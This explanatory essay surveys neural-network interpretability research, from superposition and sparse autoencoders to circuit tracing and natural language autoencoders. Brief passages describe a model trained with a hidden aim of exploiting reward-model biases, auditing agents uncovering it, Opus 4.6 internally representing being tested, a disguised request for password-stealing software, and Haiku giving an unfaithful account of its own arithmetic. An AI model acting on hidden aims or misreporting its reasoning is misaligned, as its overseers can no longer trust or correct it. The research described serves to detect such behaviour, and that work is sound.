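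*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two features. A cat sets both neurons to 1, and a car sets the first to 1 and the second to −1. The first neuron responds to both, even though each feature could have had its own neuron. Finding polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't prove that a network has more features than neurons.

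### Labelling 307,200 neurons

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tried to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 307,200 neurons. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 some passages that activated it and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token in other passages. They scored each explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

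Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% "by our most generous measure". The explanations of these neurons scored above 0.7, which means that the predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the activations. When the researchers scored the explanations only on randomly chosen passages, the share fell to 0.2%.

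A low score can mean either that a neuron has no simple meaning or that GPT-4 explained it badly. People did no better with a small one-layer model that Anthropic studied in the same year. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, researchers need to find the directions that stand for features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train for this purpose, on activations from one place in the original model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe the encoder, which is the first of its two halves. In simplified notation, the whole procedure is:

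1. **Encode.** Turn the activations x into a much longer list of feature activations, f = max(0, E(x − b) + c). Each row of the table of weights E checks for one direction, and b and c are lists of constants.
2. **Decode.** Rebuild the original activations from the features: x̂ = Df + b. Each column of D is the direction that one feature contributes.
3. **Measure the loss.** This is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features at once.
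4. **Train.** Adjust E, D, b and c to reduce the loss over a very large number of activations.
5. **Label.** Read the passages that activate each feature most and describe what they share.

If an autoencoder has found the three directions in the example above, with the constants at zero and λ = 0.1, then f for a cat alone is (1, 0, 0). The reconstruction is perfect, so the loss is just the penalty of 0.1. For a cat and a car, f is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), half the true size. The squared error is 0.25, and the penalty of 0.1 brings the loss to 0.35. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations by switching on many features at once, and none of them would need to be meaningful.

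In the one-layer model, Anthropic's researchers found features for DNA sequences and Arabic script, and the median feature scored 12 on the 14-point scale. In 2024 they found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to photographs of it. When the researchers raised that feature's activation, the model described itself as the bridge.

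In July 2024, Olah wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important problem. He thought researchers had since made very significant progress on it.

### Why enthusiasm for autoencoders faded

An autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact, and the missing part has no labels even though it still affects the model's output. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When the researchers fed its reconstructions back into GPT-4, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

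The list of features also depends on the autoencoder. A larger one may split a feature for cars into several for different kinds of car. Arora and colleagues list this among the known faults, along with absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For instance, a feature labeled "begins with S" may not respond to "short" because another feature already covers that word, so anyone who trusted the label would be wrong about such exceptions.

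Researchers also began to compare autoencoders with simpler methods. *Methodological disaster zone*, which annotates a rap verse mocking the field, notes that autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench. AxBench tests how well a method can detect a concept in a model's activations or steer the model's answers towards it. One baseline for steering is to ask the model, in its prompt, to write about the concept.

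In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages. A linear classifier trained directly on the model's activations worked better than classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's features, including on kinds of message that weren't in the training data. As a result, the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

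These tests favoured the simpler methods in one respect, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for. A classifier needs labelled examples of harmful messages, while an autoencoder might reveal a feature that nobody had thought to search for. But the autoencoder has this advantage only if its features describe the model accurately and reasonably completely, and the reconstruction errors show that they leave something out.

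### The case for going back to neurons

Arora and colleagues found that some earlier comparisons with autoencoder features had put neurons at an unfair disadvantage. A layer combines its neurons' activations into a shorter list of numbers that it adds to the residual stream, and researchers had been comparing the features with those numbers instead of the activations themselves. Arora and colleagues used the activations in Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many neurons were needed to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents", when all the other neurons stayed at their average activation.

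This change cut the number of units needed about 100-fold. With a better method of choosing which neurons to keep, about 200 were enough, so neurons did as well as autoencoder features. A small number of important neurons could still be unreadable, but in another task some had recognisable roles, such as linking a city to its state.

In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further, arguing that he and others had misread the original evidence for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also says that nothing later in the network uses the car signal that seemed to be hidden among dog neurons, and that he knows of no second published example of such a signal.

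Cammarata thinks the late layers of InceptionV1 are confusing because of faults in its design. When he retrained it with improvements from later networks, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. This result is for one layer of an image model, but he thinks something similar is true of language models.

He also proposes another explanation for many neurons that look polysemantic, which he calls recursive generalization: a neuron starts with one meaning during training and then gains related ones. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

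Older networks still provide evidence against reading individual neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It found that principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, gave more complete and understandable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata's claim that newer designs are more readable could explain this, but it also means that his results for one design may not apply to another.

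### What does the 90% figure count?

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles do a single main job, though many also respond to a few minor, related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Neurons in current language models pass one weighted sum through a fixed function and multiply the result by a second weighted sum, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts the two poles separately, so a neuron that responded to ships at one pole and to tax law at the other would count as two poles with one job each, although the neuron as a whole had two unrelated jobs.

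The figure also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. A judge could count these as three jobs or as one, depending on how strict they are. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns readers not to rely too heavily on a single score. He included a rough number partly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

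The rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 doesn't measure progress, because the two studies used different tests, models and tools. In the earlier study, an explanation had to predict a neuron's activations, while the later audit assessed how many jobs each pole had.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in whether the parts of a neural network have readable meanings. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

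### Removing weak activations and predicting strong ones

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from November, reported more precise measurements on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts. A component called a router sends each token to only a few experts.

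For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2, on the usual logarithmic scale, this rise would have lowered the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

A different set of neurons is weak for each token, so this result doesn't mean that 92.2% of them are useless. It also doesn't show that the remaining activations have readable meanings. An average over many tokens can hide large effects on a few. For example, removing a weak activation that matters only when someone tries to trick the model might barely change the loss on ordinary text.

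The percentage also leaves out the neurons in the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which the researchers left unchanged. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that once the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. If all the neurons compete in a single ranking, it needs to keep 12% to stay within the same rise in loss.

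Tigges and colleagues then tested whether people could rely on short descriptions of neurons written by AI agents that had experimented on those neurons. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random passages with 95% accuracy. Random passages make this test fairly easy. The description "ships" would be enough to distinguish a passage about the Titanic from a recipe, even if the neuron responded only to the Titanic and ignored other ships.

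Even with this kind of accuracy, the second model can also produce many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the second model is right for 95% of passages where the neuron fires and 95% where it doesn't. It would probably catch the one real case but also flag about 50 others, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation at each token. The researchers switched off a neuron, replaced its strong activations with predictions based on the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The predictions repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. In another test, descriptions helped a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives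 the neurons.

All these results are best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, where the paper finds neurons have most of their influence. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, such as one that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. The post suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The suggestion is sensible, because safety researchers are most worried about what models do in unusual situations. A description that is accurate for ordinary text could fail in exactly those cases, as the pneumonia models might have failed once hospitals used them to decide whom to send home.

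### Larger models use more neurons at once

inneratom-ai repeated the test of removing weak activations on 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. The results for four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, were:

| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
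| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as the models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The number needed per token still rose steeply, because the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a person reading one label per second would need almost four hours for a single token in the smallest model and more than three days in the largest.

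The study didn't examine what the neurons respond to, so its numbers don't contradict Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token, and each could still have a clear meaning. The study is evidence about simulatability more than decomposability. inneratom-ai plans a separate test of the 90% figure and has invited Goodfire to respond.

The study did raise one doubt about the meanings. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective, with their strongest activations on few distinct tokens, but this may be partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with an ordinary clustering program instead of the router. But inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked this in the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less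 on the token.

### What a label leaves out

Whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on whether researchers look at what activates it or at how it affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that activates on a question about password-cracking software and on one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", which refers to the program John the Ripper in the first case and the evangelist John in the second. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

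Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's side, but the result depends heavily on what counts as two concepts. The John neuron, for example, contributes a single word that refers to two different things.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoders had failed a similar comparison. But the neurons needed no extra training, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further.

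Critics of Cammarata's essay mostly objected to what people might conclude from it. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier.

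Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He also thought it stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

Potts's "hunch" is a less fair description now than it was in October, before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they concern different things. Researchers who knew that a neuron in a lender's network responded to late payments would still have to work out how much it changed the decision and which other neurons cancelled its effect. There is no agreed unit for counting "inner workings", so Hilton's number is best read as a judgement that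 the field has barely started.

The weights are a further obstacle to reading a network's parts. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, which are in a language model's MLP layers. One reason is that the residual stream needs much more compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to the same 4,096 numbers in the residual stream, so their outputs must overlap.

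If Linsefors is right, the neurons could be readable while the connections between them are not. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains how this can happen. To find the connection between two parts, researchers multiply the weights with which one part writes to the residual stream by the weights with which the other reads from it. Because many parts share the stream, the result can be large even if the two parts are never active together, in which case the apparent connection plays no role in the model's behaviour on real text.

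Even perfect labels for every neuron would therefore satisfy only part of Lipton's test for decomposability. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far and that his findings were not a full solution. He regards the importance of combinations of neurons as an open question.

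## Can the builders trace how a network reaches an answer?

To explain how a network reaches an answer, its builders also need to know how its neurons act on one another. A circuit is a group of connected parts that does a particular job. Researchers have traced a few circuits almost completely in small networks and others partially in large ones.

### A network that adds on a circle

One of the best-understood networks only adds pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112. The count starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network, a small transformer (the type of network used in today's language models), on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Then they worked out from its weights and activations how it adds.

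The network turns numbers into angles. It uses five circles at once, and on circle k the number a sits at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. Training settled on k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each circle, the network does the following:

1. **Look up** the sine and cosine of wₖa and wₖb.
2. **Combine** them to add the angles: cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb), with a similar formula for the sine.
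3. **Score** every possible answer c by cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.

The network then adds up the scores from the five circles and picks the answer with the highest total. One circle would not be enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. This table shows the scores if all the circles count equally:

| Circle (k) | Right answer | Answer that is 8 too high |
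| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 |

A formula can fit a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it, so Nanda and colleagues tested theirs by changing the network's activations and output. They replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from simple formulas, each using a single circle. Accuracy didn't change, and the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five circles from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five circles reduced the loss by 70%.

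The formula also explained why the network improved so suddenly during training. The network soon memorised its training examples but failed on new pairs until about round 10,000, when it quickly became almost perfect. The researchers measured how well the five circles worked on their own and found that the circuit had been forming gradually since about round 1,400. The sudden improvement came later, as the network shed what it had memorised.

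This network isn't simulatable, because it has more than 200,000 weights and working through one sum by hand would take days. But it is close to decomposable, because the formulas describe most of its neurons precisely. A person can therefore understand how a network works without being able to run it by hand.

The analysis took a lot of manual work on a single, very regular task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits for the same task, and proposes one abstract algorithm that covers them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of how training reliably produces the circles from random starting weights. This theory is a step towards algorithmic transparency, but only for two-layer networks that do modular addition.

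### Circuit tracing, step by step

A language model does far too many things for anyone to analyse it all in this way. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method that Anthropic developed for studying one answer at a time. The companion paper applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in commercial use. In one example, the model had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". The method works like this:

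1. **Train a replacement.** A second network learns to imitate the model's MLP layers, which contain its neurons, using features that are easier to interpret. The replacement for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for an average token. A sparse autoencoder only rebuilds activations, but this network also replaces the calculation that produces them.
2. **Correct it for one prompt.** The replacement is not accurate enough by itself. In tests on a smaller model, the best one chose the same next token only 50% of the time. So the researchers add error terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong on this prompt. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. The output then matches exactly.
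3. **Draw the attribution graph.** Each active feature becomes a point, and arrows show how strongly it pushes other features up or down. The strength of an arrow is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting the two. For example, an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 give an arrow of 1.5.
4. **Prune it.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software keeps the most influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the points and loses about 20% of the explanation. People then label the features and group similar ones by hand.
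5. **Test it on the original model.** The researchers suppress or boost a group of features and check whether the rest of the model responds as the graph predicts.

In the Dallas example, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this one. When the researchers swapped the "Texas" features for "California" features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph alone could not have established that the original model used the "Texas" features, because it traces a replacement model that might work differently.

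### A rhyme and a sum

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to test whether Haiku plans ahead when it writes a poem. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, even though the model produces one token at a time and could have written most of the line before looking for a rhyme.

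To test whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed them and boosted a feature for "green". This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, they inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended the line with it 70% of the time, often rewriting the whole line to fit. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so either the model doesn't always plan or the method sometimes misses the plan.

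They also traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the answer at roughly 92. Another used only the last digits, with features that work like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately developed the circuits it uses to add.

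The two accounts illustrate Lipton's distinction. The model's reply is a post-hoc explanation, and the trace partly answers how the model works. The reply is correct as arithmetic, so it could teach a child to add, but it would mislead an engineer trying to predict the model's mistakes. The engineer might expect an error like 85, which comes from forgetting to carry the 1, but the model answered 98 when the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6.

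The researchers had asked for a one-word answer and then for the method. If the model had written out the carrying first, those steps might have influenced the result.

The model also used the addition circuit when the sum wasn't written out. The features for 6 plus 9 activated when it predicted the publication year of volume 36 of a journal, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced them with features for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

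### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these show only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Attention is a major gap in the graphs, which show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. In one test, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that a feature marking the correct option led to the answer "B", but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Researchers have since extended the method, and Neuronpedia announced circuit tracing with attention on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, in April 2026.

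The error terms can also hide the important part of a computation. In one case, the model refused a request for password-stealing software that a user had disguised with odd spelling and capitals. Nearly all the points on the disguised words were error terms, which have no labels or incoming arrows, so nobody could trace how the model had recognised the request. Safety researchers would particularly want to understand cases like this.

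A graph normally shows only active features, but inactive ones can matter too. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model invented a fact about someone, a researcher would need to know what had switched those features off.

The replacement's mechanisms may also not match the model's closely. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both and found that the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. They also mislabelled several addition features when they relied on example texts alone, even though addition is simple enough that a label can be checked against every two-digit sum.

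Other researchers describe addition differently. They have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, much as Nanda and colleagues' small network does. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, in a joint review of circuit tracing by researchers from five organisations, warn that replacement features can "shatter" such shapes into what looks like a lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues think the two descriptions are broadly compatible. The interventions are good evidence that the pathways for size and last digit exist, but the tracing tool may have partly created the lookup tables.

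### Networks that are built to be traced

Researchers could avoid replacement models by training networks whose own connections are easier to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero, so each neuron had few connections.

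The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, software searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task while each part of the rest of the network was held at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

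The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another neuron's output is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to choose the matching closing mark. Removing the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

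A good account of a circuit should also predict new mistakes. In one model, a circuit determined whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. It averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and used two closing brackets if the average was above a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, two opening brackets among 10 tokens would give an average of 0.2, and the circuit would correctly close both. Among 40 tokens, the average would be 0.05, and it would close only one. The researchers predicted that long lists would cause this mistake, and found that they did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

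This is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible label, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The researchers examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. On more complicated tasks, some neurons still had mixed roles.

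Gao and colleagues therefore suggest using sparse models to learn what to look for in ordinary ones. They also linked the two kinds of model with "bridges", which translate activations from one to the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the ordinary model's choice of mark changed too. They describe these results as preliminary.

Sparse models also make individual weights easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can describe and test the meanings of a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary models. Lipton's test for decomposability requires such descriptions of weights as well as labelled neurons. A large share of all the weights in a sparse model meet this requirement, because the zeros need no explanation.

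### Reading words from the middle of a model

Other recent methods give up on mapping connections and instead translate a model's activations into words. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, produces a list of single words for each token at each layer. It starts from gradients, which measure how a small change in the middle of the model would affect its final layer. The researchers average these over 1,000 texts, and over the current token and all later ones:

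J = average of ∂(final layer) / ∂(middle layer)

To read an activation, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last step, which turns the final layer's output into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit biases in reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias".

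The paper argues that these word-like representations act as a shared workspace for the model's reasoning. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The term "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in neuroscience, but the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the workspace to the small part of a person's brain activity that they can describe and control.

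The lens misses a lot. It mostly finds ideas that fit in a single token, its output is largely unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the workspace. It also describes what an activation does on average, which may differ from what the activation did in a particular answer. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, accepts the paper's key claims. It predicts that the lens will be "useful (but limited)", for example in suggesting explanations of odd behaviour that people can then test.

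Natural language autoencoders produce whole paragraphs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that earlier tools, such as attribution graphs, taught researchers a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. A verbaliser, V, turns an activation h into text, and a reconstructor, R, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the error:

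‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The finished pairs recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French made little difference, so the text doesn't seem to be mainly a hidden code between the two copies.

Anyone can read these paragraphs, but they raise the problem of faithfulness again. Training encourages faithfulness more in the verbaliser than in the explaining model in Lipton's game example, because the verbaliser's text has to carry information about the activation. But false text can do that too. If a passage is about a Korean dynasty, naming the wrong king from that dynasty may still help the reconstructor.

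Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser often made false claims about the text the model was reading, and that training didn't reduce the rate. Its claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred over several tokens. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but nobody can check claims about what the model suspects or intends that way.

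They therefore intervened again. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete the couplet about the carrot, and the verbaliser's text at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in that text, converted it back into an activation, and used the difference to alter the model. When the change was strong enough, the model produced the new rhyme about half the time. So the text had captured something that influenced the model, but not the whole plan.

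The method has also helped to find faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The verbaliser's text suggested that, well before replying, the model was treating the user as a native speaker of the other language. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The text only had to give the researchers a lead, as LIME did with the religious newsgroups, and the training data confirmed it.

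### Handing the search to AI agents

Much of this research is slow because people have to inspect features, group them and design tests. AI agents can now do some of this work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents the verbaliser and asked them to investigate the model that human teams had studied earlier, which had a hidden aim of pleasing reward models. These agents found the cause more often than agents with other tools, and sometimes found it without seeing the training data.

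Every successful human team had seen that data, so the agents' results are better evidence that a model's activations can reveal a planted aim.

Automation also makes it practical to check far more material. The researchers had a model grade the verbaliser's text at 50 tokens in each conversation to measure how often Opus 4.6 internally represented being in a test. Two of them graded 186 of these texts by hand, and their grades matched the model's on 97%. This supports the grading but not the accuracy of the texts, because even a perfect grader would record a suspicion that the verbaliser had invented.

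So far, agents have done more to speed up searching a model than to make tracing it more complete. An agent's report of its findings may be convincing, but it is another post-hoc explanation that someone still has to test on the model.

### From one answer to the whole model

The public can now make traces too. Anthropic released its tracing tools for open-weight models in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the joint review, which calls them "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To find any general method the model uses, researchers have to compare many traces and test what they share.

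Builders can trace how a network reaches its answers thoroughly when the task is small. Nanda and colleagues could check their formula against all 12,769 input pairs. Ameisen and colleagues examined Haiku's addition features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and most of the connections made sense. But nobody can list every conversation a chatbot might have, and the same model may use different steps to answer a slightly different question.

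Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs", meaning that they show a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. One well-tested trace is enough to show that a model can plan a rhyme, but a thousand traces with no sign of deception would not show that the model never deceives, especially if the method gives a clear picture of only a quarter of prompts.

If a lender traced one refusal and confirmed the result by intervening in the network, it could show the applicant that late payments had caused the decision. That one trace would not show how the network treats other applicants.

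## Is it true that nobody understands how neural networks work?

In November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked a university audience who fully understands how systems such as GPT and Claude work. The options included mathematicians, employees of the big labs, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Shoshany's answer was no one, because "AIs are black boxes". Henry, who was in the audience, agrees that nobody fully understands these systems, but he thinks the answer merges the claim that people can't look inside with the claim that they don't yet fully understand what they see there.

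Journalists make a broader claim. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, write that developers don't know exactly what their AI can do and can't fully control it because they don't fully understand it. The claim that nobody understands neural networks could mean that nobody can look inside one, that nobody knows what procedure it follows, or that nobody can say why it gave a particular answer. It could also mean that nobody can predict what training will produce, or that nobody could ever understand the result.

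### What people can already see

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can examine its internals. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. The paper concludes that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden.

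Engineers know which multiplications and additions a network performs, because they chose its architecture, but they usually don't know what those operations achieve together. Nanda and colleagues, for example, had every number in their small network before they worked out that it adds by combining angles. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues from many organisations, states that in almost all cases developers don't understand the mechanisms that training produces.

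Researchers can sometimes say why a large model gave a particular answer. Anthropic's circuit tracing gave researchers satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Beisbart (2026) writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists "struggle" to understand why AI systems produce certain outputs, which is more accurate than saying that nobody can.

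### What theory guarantees about training

The claim that nobody can predict what training will produce is about algorithmic transparency, which requires proving the outcome in advance. Linear regression meets that requirement. Simon and colleagues explain that classical theory gives guarantees for simple models like this, but that neural networks train more easily, and do better on new data, than the theory can guarantee or explain. Engineers have found most methods for training neural networks by trial and error.

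Theorists do have a guarantee for one kind of network. If a network is extremely wide, with a huge number of neurons in each layer, and its random starting weights have a suitable scale, then training hardly moves any single weight. The output then stays very close to

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where θ is the list of weights, θ₀ is the list of their starting values, and ∇f(x; θ₀) measures how the output for input x responds to a small change in each weight at the start. Only θ changes during training, so the output is a linear function of the weights. With squared error, the loss is then bowl-shaped, as it is in linear regression, and mathematicians can write down the model that training will reach.

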